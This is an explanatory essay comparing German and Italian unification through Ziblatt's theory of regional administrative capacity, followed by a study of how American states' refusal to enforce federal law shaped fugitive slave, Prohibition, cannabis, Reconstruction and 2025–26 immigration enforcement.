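Prussia led the unification of Germany, and Piedmont, a kingdom in the north-west, led that of Italy. The German Empire of 1871 let Bavaria, Saxony and some two dozen other states keep their governments, officials and direct taxes, while the Kingdom of Italy abolished the old states and ruled through appointed prefects. From their strength alone, one might have expected Prussia to absorb its neighbours and Piedmont to bargain with them. Prussia had about half the future empire's people even before it annexed several neighbours in 1866, and it defeated Austria that summer in seven weeks. Piedmont had less than a fifth of Italy's people and needed a French army to beat Austria in 1859.

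The leaders' ideas do not explain the difference. In 1858 Piedmont's prime minister, Camillo Cavour, agreed with Napoleon III of France on a plan for an Italian confederation under the Pope. According to The Frumious Consortium's *Structuring the State by Daniel Ziblatt* (2019), a blog review of Ziblatt's later book, both Cavour and Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, wrote that a centralised state on the French model would not be ideal. Regional loyalty does not explain the difference either, since both countries had plenty of it.

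The German case fits poorly with Riker's idea that a centre bargains when conquest is impossible or not worth the losses, because Prussia made large concessions from a position of strength. Ziblatt still holds that coercion and cooperation go together in founding any state. A defender of Riker could still say that France and Austria constrained Prussia, even though it was stronger than Bavaria. *Dual versus Administrative Federalism* (Mueller and Fenna, 2022) attributes Prussia's restraint partly to the other great powers, so Ziblatt has weakened Riker's account but not refuted it.

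### What a unifier needs from its regions

*Structuring the State* (Ziblatt, 2006) separates the decision to unite from the form the union takes. Trade gave a state a motive to unite and size gave it the means to act, so large commercial states led the movement, and large states with little commerce resisted it most strongly.

Once unification is under way, the leading state expects gains such as revenue, soldiers and public order. It can let a neighbour's government go on taxing, recruiting and policing in return for an agreed share, or send its own officials. The first option is cheaper and avoids a fight with the neighbour's ruler, but only a neighbour that governs effectively can provide these gains. Ziblatt calls this ability infrastructural capacity, adapting Mann's term. A region without it has little to offer in exchange for autonomy, and the leading state comes to see its government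 as an obstacle.

A negotiated union also needs people who can make promises for a region and keep them. Bavaria's lower house approved entry into the empire in January 1871 by 102 votes to 48, two votes more than the required two-thirds majority. This made it hard for opponents to deny that Bavaria had agreed.

The imperial constitution set out the terms of this exchange. It fixed the army's peacetime strength at 1 per cent of the population until the end of 1871, required each state to supply its share of the men, and charged the states 225 thalers a year for each soldier. Customs duties went to the empire, but state officials collected them. At first the postal service was the empire's only physical presence, as Mueller and Fenna note, and Bavaria and Württemberg ran their own post. These terms could work only if each state could count its people, find recruits and collect money.

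### The states before unification

Ziblatt compared the German and Italian states on their ability to raise taxes, conscript soldiers and control their territory. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg adopted constitutions and established parliaments in 1818 and 1819, and Saxony did so in 1831. They had professional civil services and raised about as much revenue per head as Prussia. Saxony sent more than 20,000 soldiers to fight Prussia in 1866, and Bavaria supplied two army corps as Prussia's ally in 1870.

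In Italy, only Piedmont kept its constitution and parliament after the revolutions of 1848 and 1849. It raised about twice as much revenue per head as the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which covered the whole south and had over a third of Italy's people. The southern kingdom's Bourbon rulers did not conscript soldiers in Sicily. Schooling is another rough sign of each government's reach into society. Around 1861, about nine in ten children of primary-school age were enrolled in Piedmont, but fewer than one in five were in the south.

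These figures reflect policy choices as well as administrative capacity. The Bourbons kept taxes low partly to avoid unrest, and they exempted Sicily from conscription as a concession to the island. Piedmont taxed heavily to pay for wars and railways. But a government that had chosen not to build tax and recruitment offices still had none to offer a unifier in 1860.

Ziblatt argues fairly convincingly that wealth does not explain the gap. Prussia was about 1.9 times as wealthy per head as the states it absorbed and Piedmont about 1.7 times, so the two unifiers faced similar differences in wealth. He also found only a very weak correlation between a region's income and his measures of capacity. Regional differences in income inequality, as distinct from average wealth, remain a possible rival explanation. Erfurth (2021) finds that these differences were larger in Italy than in Germany.

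### The collapse of the southern administration

Giuseppe Garibaldi, a nationalist commander, landed in Sicily in May 1860 with about a thousand volunteers. The Bourbon army had more than 20,000 soldiers on the island, yet Palermo fell within a month. Police and officials fled, and peasants rose against landowners. In June King Francis II restored a constitution and offered Piedmont an alliance, which might have left Italy with two kingdoms. By then he could barely keep order in Naples, his capital. His police chief, Liborio Romano, recruited members of the Camorra, the city's criminal underworld, as policemen. Romano soon became interior minister. The king left Naples on 6 September, and Romano welcomed Garibaldi there the next day.

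Francis still had tens of thousands of soldiers north of Naples, and his fortress at Gaeta held out until February 1861, but his administration in the city had gone over to Garibaldi months earlier. Because his army had no functioning government behind it, Piedmont had no reason to offer the south autonomy. This is further evidence that force alone does not secure a region's authority.

Piedmont changed its plans as the south collapsed. Jansen (2017), in *Region*, recounts that in summer 1860 the interior minister, Luigi Carlo Farini, proposed six political regions, all outside the south. In November his successor, Marco Minghetti, proposed a more centralised scheme in which regional governors would answer to the interior minister. Parliament rejected even that in June 1861, and in October the government suspended the regional administrations in Florence, Naples and Palermo.

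Southerners officially approved the union in October 1860, by about 1.3 million votes to 10,000 on the mainland. *Killing Federalism from Above* (Wenzel, 2015) cites Ziblatt's finding that fraud, police threats and corruption marred the vote. Without a southern parliament, nobody could negotiate conditions on the region's behalf.

Piedmont did not benefit quickly from absorbing the south. When the new government called up former Bourbon soldiers, only about 20,000 of an expected 72,000 reported. Around 100,000 troops were eventually fighting a southern revolt against the new state's taxes, conscription and other demands. Jansen writes that this conflict killed and wounded more people than all the unification wars against Austria, but that it is impossible to know whether a less centralised policy would have prevented it.

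Italy's leaders also had reasons to centralise that had little to do with southern incapacity. Jansen thinks the most important was that Piedmont's elite wanted to extend its existing institutions rather than create a new state. Wenzel adds that Piedmont was short of money in 1860 and stood to gain a larger tax base. He also argues that Italy's traditions of local self-government could have supported a federation, but those traditions belonged mainly to cities and would not have supplied a government for the whole south.

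Tuscany and Lombardy fit Ziblatt's argument less well. Both had comparatively orderly administrations, but their rulers were Habsburgs, whom Italian nationalists regarded as foreign. Cavour's envoy had tried to negotiate with Tuscany before its grand duke fled in April 1859. Piedmont's problem there was the lack of a legitimate government to negotiate with, more than the lack of a competent civil service, and it could keep many of the officials while abolishing the state they had worked for.

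### Beyond Germany and Italy

Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, so Ziblatt also classified the seventeen largest states of western Europe by the institutions their regions had when the modern state was founded:

| Regional institutions at the founding | Federal outcome | Unitary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modern regional parliaments | Switzerland (1848), Germany (1871), Austria (1920) | Denmark (1849) |
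| No modern regional parliaments | None | Thirteen states, including Italy and the Netherlands |

If the three federations had been scattered at random among the seventeen states, the chance of all three falling among the four with regional parliaments would be about 1 in 170, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the classification covers parliaments, constitutions and administrative systems, not how much tax regions collected or how many soldiers they raised. A region with its own parliament and constitution also already resembles a member of a federation, which makes the association less surprising than it would seem from the odds alone.

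Denmark is the clear exception. Ziblatt suggests that it lacked a federal ideology in 1849, which would mean that a federation needs people who want one as well as capable regions. The Netherlands fits partly because he chose 1815 as his date. Reformers backed by France had ended the provinces' sovereignty in 1798, which left them weak by then. A panel outline from ECPR, a European association of political scientists, describes the country's change from one of Europe's most federal states to one of its most centralised. The same outline describes a similar attempt in Spain that never fully succeeded. Ziblatt's theory is about unification, so it does not cover Belgium, which was a unitary state from its founding in the 1830s and became a federation in 1993 by giving power to its regions.

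Bednar points out in her review of *Structuring the State* that the book's first chapter barely defines the components of capacity, and that the data divide Germany from Italy less sharply than the argument does. She still found the comparison compelling and said it had changed her thinking about how federations begin.

A later study partly answers the complaint about too few cases. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011), in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, tested a broader form of the idea on colonial empires and present-day countries. They argue that the more centralised a subordinate territory already is, the more its ruler will leave to local authorities. Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, found this pattern in Britain's African colonies but not in France's, where administrators followed a more uniform, centralised plan. So a capable local government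 seems to make delegation possible, but a ruler may still refuse to delegate.

### The German kings and the fate of Hanover

Germany's regional states also had kings and princes with armies and foreign allies, and these may have protected the states more than their tax offices did. Mueller and Fenna accept that the states' working administrations made a new federal one unnecessary, but add that replacing them would have insulted the rulers whose consent Bismarck wanted. The rulers also received seats for their governments in the Bundesrat, the upper house.

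In 1866 Prussia defeated both Hanover and Saxony. Both had working administrations, yet Prussia annexed Hanover and left Saxony in place. Ziblatt gives two reasons in a footnote. Hanover lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces, and France and Austria insisted on Saxony's independence but not on Hanover's. Administrative capacity made Saxony a usable partner, but Prussia spared it rather than Hanover because of geography and foreign pressure.

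Bismarck also bought consent. He used the fortune Prussia had confiscated from Hanover's king to secretly pay King Ludwig II of Bavaria, who formally proposed in 1870 that the Prussian king become emperor. The centre buys off West the same way in the two-subunit game.

Ziblatt does not separate the value of Bavaria's administration from the bargaining power of its king, and later evidence only partly does so. The German monarchies fell in 1918, but the Länder survived as governments with their own officials, so something besides royal bargaining power must have sustained them. In Canada's founding in 1867, however, Quebec's ability to withhold consent mattered more than how efficiently it governed. Some of Canada's leading founders wanted a more centralised country, but Quebec's leaders refused federal supervision of their administration, according to Mueller and Fenna.

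A central government can stop depending on unreliable regions without absorbing them, as the United States did. Before 1787 Congress relied on the states for money and soldiers and often received too little. The Constitution gave the federal government its own taxes, courts and officials, and left the states in charge of most domestic matters. The states had often been able to pay but unwilling, and no single state was strong enough to annex the rest. Ziblatt's choice between delegation and absorption therefore applies best where one dominant state is uniting the others.

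### Founding a federation and keeping one

Bednar observes that Ziblatt explains how federations begin but not how they last. Germany has become more centralised since 1871, while Italy has given its regions more power. Ziblatt's comparison of the two foundings cannot explain either change, and neither the longer list of European states nor the study of colonial rule explains how federations last.

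A centre that needs capable regional governments at the start may later stop needing them. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and customary chiefs in eastern Congo, describes this on a small scale. Where a chief had more power over villagers than the armed group did, the group tended to rule through him. His help made the group more acceptable to villagers, and over time it collected more taxes itself and took over administering justice.

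Regions can also lose their position by becoming weaker. Garfias and Sellars studied sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Mexico, where the Spanish Crown first governed through local elites. They find that rapid population decline helped the Crown move to direct rule by reducing both the threat of rebellion and the elites' incentive to resist.

Germany went through a sequence similar to the Congo's, though much more slowly. By the 1920s, the Weimar Republic's national government was carrying out more of its own laws and had taken over most tax collection, but the states (Länder) still ran the police, schools and courts. Most state officials stayed on after the Nazi takeover of 1933. The administrative competence that had made the states useful partners for Bismarck was therefore also available to a government that was abolishing their autonomy.

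## Federal laws that failed when states would not enforce them

Some American states have ordered their officials not to help enforce particular federal laws. Such a law stays in force, but someone must still detect violations, make arrests, hold suspects and persuade juries to convict. The federal government has usually relied on local people for much of this work.

How well a fine deters illegal sales depends on how often sellers are caught. To use invented numbers, suppose local police catch 1 illegal sale in 100 and the fine is $1,000, so a seller loses an average of $10 per sale. If the police stop looking and federal agents catch only 1 sale in 10,000, the average loss falls to 10 cents. Raising the fine to $100,000 would bring the average back to $10, but jurors may refuse to convict if the penalty seems out of proportion to the offense.

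Richman (2025), in *Sanctuary, Supremacy, History, and the Deep Country*, argues that the federal government has never been able to enforce criminal law on a large scale across the country, and that it has failed badly when it tried to override local opinion. State and local police far outnumber federal officers and know the places and people involved. His thesis concerns criminal enforcement, but the federal government collects income tax from well over 100 million people without the police, largely because employers withhold the money and report what they pay.

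### What the federal government may not order

In 1837 Edward Prigg helped take Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania into slavery in Maryland, without the certificate that Pennsylvania law required. Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the state's law because it obstructed a slaveholder's constitutional right to recapture people. But Justice Joseph Story also wrote that states had no duty to provide the means to carry out federal tasks, so they could withhold help.

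The Court made this idea a general rule only in the 1990s. The anti-commandeering rule, which the Court bases on the Tenth Amendment, bars Congress from making states enact or run federal programmes. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court held that Congress could not force states to take ownership of radioactive waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not require local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers.

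*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions, striking down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. McNulty (2020), in *A Doctrine Without Exception*, lists the Court's three reasons for the rule: it protects liberty by dividing power, lets voters see which government to blame, and prevents Congress from shifting the cost of its programmes onto the states.

The rule leaves the federal government several other options:

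- **Grants with conditions.** In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed drinking under the age of 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it found a threat to all of a state's Medicaid money coercive, since this was over 10 per cent of a typical state's budget. Conditions must also be clear and relevant to the grant, as Lee (2026), in *Data Sanctuaries*, explains.
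- **Voluntary agreements.** Federal agencies can recruit any police force that is willing to help.
- **Direct enforcement.** Federal officers can enforce federal law themselves, and states may not obstruct them. Kudrin, Thomas and Vattikonda (2025), in *Can the U.S. Government Compel States to Enforce Immigration Law?*, contrast two court decisions on this. Illinois could close its jails to immigration detainees even though this raised federal costs, but a county in Washington State could not keep deportation flights out of its airport.

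State judges are a partial exception to the rule, because the Constitution binds them to apply federal law. Whether the rule covers information-sharing is unsettled. A 1996 law requires states to let their officials share a person's immigration status with federal authorities. Several trial courts have held it unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court in New York upheld it in 2020.

Gardner (2019), in *Immigrant Sanctuary as the "Old Normal"*, argues that custom protected local police from federal control long before the Court did. Gardner says that for most of American history, federal officials avoided even seeming to manage local police because the public feared a national police state. The evidence is better for the 1920s than for the early republic. By Gardner's figures, there were only about 2,900 state and local police officers in 1850, so early Congresses had few police to command.

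### People who escaped slavery

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 let a slaveholder seize an alleged fugitive and ask a federal judge or local magistrate for permission to remove that person. In response, Northern states passed personal liberty laws. Some states made it a crime to take anyone away without the state's approval, and after *Prigg* several barred their officials from helping with recapture and prohibited the use of their jails for it.

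Congress responded in 1850 by creating a federal enforcement system. Federal commissioners heard claims without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for ordering a return and $5 for refusing one. Marshals could order bystanders to help, and people who obstructed a return faced up to six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. Gardner points out that neither Act gave local police an official role, and that the 1850 Act bypassed the states' criminal justice systems.

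Bypassing state officials could be expensive. In May 1854 federal officers in Boston arrested Anthony Burns, who had escaped slavery in Virginia. A crowd attacked the courthouse, and a guard died. On 2 June well over 1,000 soldiers, marines and militiamen marched Burns to a ship. A common estimate puts the cost at about $40,000, some 33 times the $1,200 that Bostonians had offered for his freedom. Even then the federal government needed help from the local militia, which the mayor had called out. Massachusetts passed a stricter personal liberty law in 1855, and federal officers never returned another fugitive from the state.

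The historian Stanley Campbell traced 332 fugitive slave cases between 1850 and 1860. Slaveholders took 141 people back without a hearing. Another 191 came before federal tribunals, which sent back 157, or 82 per cent. The tribunals therefore returned about 16 people a year, while the censuses of 1850 and 1860 recorded roughly 800 to 1,000 escapes a year. The comparison is loose, since many people who escaped never left the South, but it suggests that slaveholders had more trouble finding and seizing people in the North than winning before a tribunal.

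States that went beyond withholding help usually lost the legal dispute. Richman recounts that in 1858 an Ohio constable tried to serve a kidnapping warrant on the federal marshal and others who had seized John Price, but backed down when they threatened to have him prosecuted. A crowd then freed Price. Wisconsin's highest court released Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor who had helped free Joshua Glover from a Milwaukee jail. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), but by then Glover was in Canada.

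Juries were less predictable. In 1851, a slaveholder died in a fight with people resisting recapture at Christiana, Pennsylvania, and prosecutors charged dozens of people with treason. A jury acquitted the first defendant within minutes, and prosecutors dropped the other treason charges. But in Ohio, juries convicted two of Price's rescuers.

The slave states had wanted stronger federal enforcement. When South Carolina seceded in 1860, its declaration listed the northern personal liberty laws among its grievances.

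### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, in force from 1920, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks and gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. The Supreme Court held that year that this did not oblige the states to help, although the amendment's supporters had thought it did.

The federal Prohibition Unit started with about 1,550 field agents. By mid-1930 its successor had roughly 2,800 enforcement officers, one for every 43,000 Americans. Many were poorly paid or corrupt, and the service dismissed about 1,600 employees for misconduct in its first decade.

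On 1 June 1923 Governor Al Smith signed the repeal of New York's prohibition law. This left about 250 federal agents to do most of the work that 25,000 state and local officers had been responsible for, according to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998). *U.S. Affairs*, a news report from that June, says Washington planned to send New York the largest staff it could.

But New York's enforcement was failing before the repeal. One supporter of repeal said that 13,000 indictments under the state law had led to only 18 convictions. Even if that figure is exaggerated, jurors and judges in New York City seem to have stopped applying the law before the legislature repealed it. Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts later repealed their laws too. Time reported that Wisconsin acted after a referendum in which repeal won by 142,000 votes.

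Police sometimes helped enforce Prohibition even when their state legislature refused to pass an enforcement law. Maryland never passed one, and its governor opposed Prohibition, but its police regularly held offenders until federal agents could collect them. Gardner takes this example from the Wickersham Commission, which President Herbert Hoover appointed in 1929 to study law enforcement.

President Calvin Coolidge lent Philadelphia a Marine general, Smedley Butler, to run its police. Officers made about 6,000 arrests in the first eight months of 1925, but only 212 people were convicted. Gardner thinks public hostility to Prohibition was probably part of the reason. In Casper, Wyoming, federal prosecutors charged the mayor, the police chief and the county sheriff with conspiracy, but Richman reports that a jury acquitted them.

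The federal courts also struggled with the number of cases. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) found that liquor prosecutions had increased sevenfold in five years. Prosecutors cleared the backlog by letting defendants plead guilty to minor offences. In the year to June 1930, 41 per cent of convictions across the federal courts led to imprisonment, but in three congested city districts only 4 to 6 per cent did. Organised bootleggers could treat their employees' fines as a business expense.

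Coolidge lacked the police to enforce Prohibition, so in May 1926 he issued an executive order that let state and local officers become federal Prohibition agents for a dollar a year. California's federal administrator had asked for the order because traffickers avoided crackdowns by moving to the next county. Politicians from both parties objected, and the White House soon limited the order to parts of California. By December Lincoln Andrews, the official in charge of enforcement, was calling federal attempts to absorb local police a "big mistake". This is Gardner's best evidence for a custom of police autonomy, because the order caused an outcry even though it was voluntary. But some of the anger may have been about Prohibition itself.

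According to Post's *Federalism, positive law, and the emergence of the American administrative state*, the Supreme Court regularly upheld the methods federal officers used, so it was not the obstacle to enforcement.

### Cannabis

Police across the United States made about 870,000 cannabis arrests in 2007. The legal scholar Robert Mikos estimated that federal authorities handled about 1 per cent of the country's cannabis cases, so a state that repealed its own ban could end nearly all enforcement within its borders. The Supreme Court later made clear in *Murphy* that Congress cannot stop a state from repealing such a ban.

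California legalised medical cannabis in 1996. In 2002 county deputies and federal agents visited Diane Monson, who grew cannabis at home on a doctor's advice. The deputies decided that state law allowed her six plants, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could ban even home-grown medical cannabis. Even after this ruling, the federal government could not send agents to every home grower in California.

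At the start of 2026, about 40 states allowed medical use of cannabis and 24 had legalised recreational use. In Colorado, which legalised recreational use in 2012, cannabis arrests fell from about 13,200 that year to 4,300 in 2019, although the drug remained illegal under federal law.

Since December 2014 Congress has also attached a rider to its yearly spending laws that bars the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with states' medical cannabis laws. Richman cites its repeated renewal as a sign that the federal government learned from Prohibition. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) that defendants can use the rider to halt a prosecution if they fully complied with state law. But the rider does not cover recreational cannabis or make medical cannabis legal under federal law. If Congress let it lapse, prosecutors could charge people for sales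 made while it was in force, usually within five years of the sale.

A shop selling recreational cannabis under a state licence was therefore still breaking federal law in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to move cannabis faster from Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, to Schedule III. Rescheduling does not legalise these shops, because federal law allows the sale of Schedule III drugs only through approved medical channels.

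It would, however, remove one way in which the federal government reaches cannabis businesses without the cooperation of local police. Companies that trade in Schedule I drugs cannot deduct ordinary expenses from their taxable income. A shop that sells $1 million of cannabis, pays $500,000 for its stock and spends $400,000 on wages and rent makes $100,000 but owes tax on $500,000. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, the bill is $105,000, more than its whole profit.

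### Refusal, public opinion and cost

States mostly refused to enforce laws that many of their residents disliked, so it is hard to tell whether refusal or public opinion made the laws fail. States where the two diverged, such as Virginia and Kansas, are more informative. Both had strict prohibition laws and paid for special enforcement, and their officials worked closely with federal agents. The Wickersham Commission still found persistent liquor trafficking in their cities, and arrests for drunkenness in Richmond, Virginia's capital, rose by more than a third in five years. Prohibition could therefore fail even where the state government enforced it.

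The Commission put more weight on public opinion and on the profits from illegal alcohol. Smugglers could make money even if only one boatload in five got through. Prohibition failed in the sense that it came nowhere near abolishing drinking, but it did reduce it. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent.

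Cost only partly explains why the federal government could not enforce Prohibition itself. The Prohibition Bureau spent about $15 million in 1930, less than half of 1 per cent of the federal budget, although the Coast Guard and customs service spent additional money on enforcement. Congress could have paid for many more agents. The Commission considered a unified national police force to enforce Prohibition but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the Constitution. The federal incapacity that Richman describes was therefore partly a political choice, which a later Congress could reverse.

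The most likely explanation combines all three. When states refused to enforce a law, enforcement became much more expensive, and public opinion determined whether Congress would pay for it. The fall in arrests in Colorado suggests that a state's withdrawal from enforcement can have a large effect, but Congress also chose not to replace the missing police, and by then most Americans supported legalisation. State refusal alone did not remove either of the older laws. Congress repealed the Fugitive Slave Acts in 1864, during the Civil War, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in 1933. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* describes the campaign for repeal as based on arguments about individual liberty and rising crime as well as state sovereignty.

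Defeating a federal law also may not keep the federal government small. McGirr (2024), in *An Experiment in Federal Centralization*, argues that Prohibition permanently increased federal authority, partly through the growing FBI and the new Federal Bureau of Narcotics. The states won the dispute over alcohol but faced a stronger federal police afterwards. This limits how far refusal supports the broad version of the claim, since refusal may protect a state's choices on one subject while the federal government builds the means to rely less on the states later.

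### The Reconstruction Amendments

The federal government's dependence on local officials also protected white supremacist rule. After the Civil War, three constitutional amendments abolished slavery, promised everyone equal protection of the laws, and banned racial discrimination in voting. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups attacked Black citizens who tried to use these rights, and southern officials often did nothing or took part.

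For a few years the federal government enforced the amendments itself. In 1871 President Ulysses Grant suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, in nine South Carolina counties, and troops helped arrest hundreds of suspected Klansmen. Federal juries that included many Black men convicted some of them. Prosecutions under the Civil Rights Act of 1871 rose from 314 that year to 1,304 in 1873, then fell to 25 in 1878, according to figures Gardner cites.

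The decline occurred partly because the trials were expensive and strained the courts, northern voters lost interest, and the political settlement after the 1876 election ended Reconstruction. The Supreme Court also weakened the laws. After white attackers killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, prosecutors won only three convictions, and the Court threw them out in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876). Richman writes that after the troops left, state and local authorities left the amendments largely unenforced, and federal officials accepted this because they lacked the staff or the will to act.

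This history complicates the idea that refusal lets local people resist a distant government. Black southerners were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi, and they needed federal enforcement. The "local opinion" that prevailed was that of the white people who controlled the sheriffs' offices and, increasingly, the juries. Richman similarly concedes that working with local police makes federal agencies attend to local views, or at least to those the police share.

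The Voting Rights Act of 1965 shows that the federal government could sometimes overcome such resistance. It sent federal examiners to register voters where local registrars had turned Black applicants away, and it required some states to get approval before changing their election rules. Black registration in Mississippi rose from about 7 to 60 per cent in two years. Civil rights workers and Black residents did much of the organising. The government did not need Mississippi's police because it had to supervise or replace a limited number of county registrars, whose names and offices it already knew, rather than find millions of hidden offenders.

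## Immigration enforcement in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Congress never funded enough federal agents to enforce Prohibition or the cannabis ban without local police, but it has given immigration enforcement much more money. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, had an annual budget of about $10 billion when a July 2025 law gave it roughly $75 billion more to spend over four years. Many Democratic-led states restrict the help their police give ICE, while Texas and Florida require local agencies to cooperate. Comparing these states gives some idea of what the federal government can do with and without local help.

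### Two routes to an arrest

ICE can take custody of someone local police have already jailed, usually on an unrelated charge. Otherwise its officers have to find the person at home, at work, on the street, in court or at a routine appointment with ICE. *Sanctuary Isn't What You Think*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, notes that arrests in jails are safer and take far less of ICE's resources.

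When police book a suspect, the fingerprints go automatically to the immigration authorities. If ICE wants the person, it can send the jail a detainer, which asks the jail to give notice before releasing the prisoner and to hold them for up to 48 more hours. According to the National Immigration Forum, the prisoner remains legally in local custody until ICE arrives, so a county that holds someone unlawfully may be liable. Courts treat detainers as requests, in line with the anti-commandeering rule. Massachusetts's highest court went further in 2017, ruling that state law gave officers no power to hold anyone on a detainer alone. A state can refuse detainers, but ICE still receives the fingerprints and so learns whom the police have arrested.

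ICE deputises local officers under 287(g) agreements, named after a section of immigration law added in 1996. Two of the three kinds of agreement cover only people already in jail. The third, the Task Force Model, lets officers question and detain suspected immigration violators during ordinary patrols, for example at a traffic stop. The federal government dropped this model in 2012 after the Justice Department found racial profiling by participating agencies in Arizona and North Carolina, according to *Force Multiplied*, a report for the advocacy group FWD.us (Silveira and Rose, 2026). The Trump administration revived it in January 2025.

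### The growth in street arrests

The best evidence on the two routes comes from ICE's own records, which the Deportation Data Project, a university-based group, obtained through a lawsuit. Blair and Hausman (2026), in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*, used records running to 10 March 2026. They compared January 2026, roughly the peak, with the average month in the second half of 2024:

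| | Change by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transfers from jails and prisons | About 2 times |
| Street arrests | 11 times |
| All ICE arrests leading to detention | 4.4 times |
| Deportations after an ICE arrest | 5 times |

"Street arrests" here means all arrests outside jails and prisons. Based on the multiples, their share of all arrests rose from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

The federal government also carried out much of the rest of immigration enforcement without the states. The number of people in detention on a given day after an arrest inside the country rose from about 14,000 to 57,000. ICE made room mostly by using more of the beds it already had access to, some of which were free because fewer people were arriving at the border. Large new or reopened facilities supplied less than a quarter of the extra space. ICE also released far fewer people. Among detainees with no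 conviction and no earlier deportation order, the share released within 60 days fell from 35 to 7 per cent.

Both researchers have worked for immigrants' rights organisations, including on lawsuits against ICE, but they have published their data and code. Their national totals show that ICE can make many more street arrests than before. The totals do not show how much local police helped with those arrests, because they combine states that were willing to help with states that were not.

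### Cooperating and refusing states

The Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns to reduce incarceration, compared states using the same project's data. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein (2025), in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, found that 48 per cent of ICE arrests between 21 May and 15 October 2025 took place in local jails and other lock-ups. The share varied enormously by state. These are arrests per 100,000 residents, rounded and scaled to a four-month period:

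| State | Policy on helping ICE | In jails | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Requires it | 64 | 46 | 110 |
| Florida | Requires it | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| Tennessee | Requires it | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Massachusetts | Restricts it | 3 | 39 | 43 |
| New Jersey | Mixed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| California | Restricts it | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| New York | Restricts it | 3 | 24 | 26 |
| Illinois | Restricts it | 4 | 17 | 21 |
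| Oregon | Restricts it | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| West Virginia | Favours it | 8 | 4 | 13 |

The scaling uses 128 days for a period that lasted 148, so every rate is about 16 per cent too high. This does not affect comparisons between states.

Illinois has some of the strictest rules. Local police may not transfer anyone to immigration agents, let agents speak to a prisoner by telephone or set up a traffic perimeter for them, though there are exceptions, such as when ICE has a criminal warrant. New Jersey bans 287(g) agreements, but some sheriffs have let ICE into their jails, and half of the immigration arrests in the state took place in lock-ups. A ban on formal agreements therefore achieves little if sheriffs still let ICE in.

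Restricting ICE's access to jails only partly limits arrests. Massachusetts jails supplied very few people, but ICE made so many arrests elsewhere in the state that the total was not far below Tennessee's. Arrests also grew faster in states that refused to cooperate, though from lower starting points. Between the first four months of Trump's term and the following five, daily arrests rose by a factor of about 2.4 in Illinois and New York, compared with 1.6 in Texas and 1.3 in Florida.

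Rates per resident can mislead because the noncitizen share of the population varies by state. West Virginia and Oregon have similar rates in the table, but West Virginia had only 17,100 noncitizens in 2024. Stateline's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE* measured arrests from January 2025 to 10 March 2026 against the noncitizen population instead. On that measure, West Virginia had one of the highest arrest rates in the country, while Oregon was among the five states with the lowest rates of jail arrests. The other four were Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, all with strict limits on cooperation.

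Seven of the ten places with the most street arrests per noncitizen were states that cooperated with federal immigration enforcement. The other three were Maine, Minnesota and the District of Columbia. Tom Homan, Trump's "border czar", had promised to flood sanctuary cities with officers and spare places such as Florida, where every sheriff was cooperating.

Federal surges also distort the comparison. ICE arrested hundreds of people in West Virginia in a single operation in January 2026, and it chose some targets, including Minneapolis, partly because local politicians opposed it. A high street-arrest rate in a state whose jails refuse to hand people over may therefore reflect retaliation as well as the extra work of finding those people. The arrest records are also incomplete. In September 2025 ICE flew 131 people arrested around Chicago to El Paso for processing, and Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein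 could not identify them among the Illinois arrests.

The evidence that refusing detainers reduces jail arrests is strong, since the result holds on both measures and the mechanism is simple. The effect on total arrests is less certain. Prison Policy Initiative's *Cooperation with ICE doesn’t stop community arrests* (2026), which uses later data, finds fewer arrests overall in states that refuse detainers, but those states differ from cooperating ones in too many other ways for policy to explain the whole gap.

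Federal prosecutors have found a way around some refusals. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kang-Brown, 2025) describes a special unit in Los Angeles that looks for jail inmates whom it can charge with a federal crime, such as re-entering the country after deportation. Officers can then arrest them in the jail on a criminal warrant. This works only for people who may have committed such a crime, and it takes prosecutors' time.

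### Paying for local police

In December 2024 ICE had 287(g) agreements with 135 local agencies. By October 2026 more than 1,850 had joined the Task Force Model alone. Silveira and Rose estimate that ICE had deputised over 29,000 state and local officers, while it employed 11,600 deportation officers. That is 2.5 deputised officers for every deportation officer, or 2.2 to 2.8 across the range of their estimate. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents in a year, a count that includes criminal investigators as well as deportation officers.

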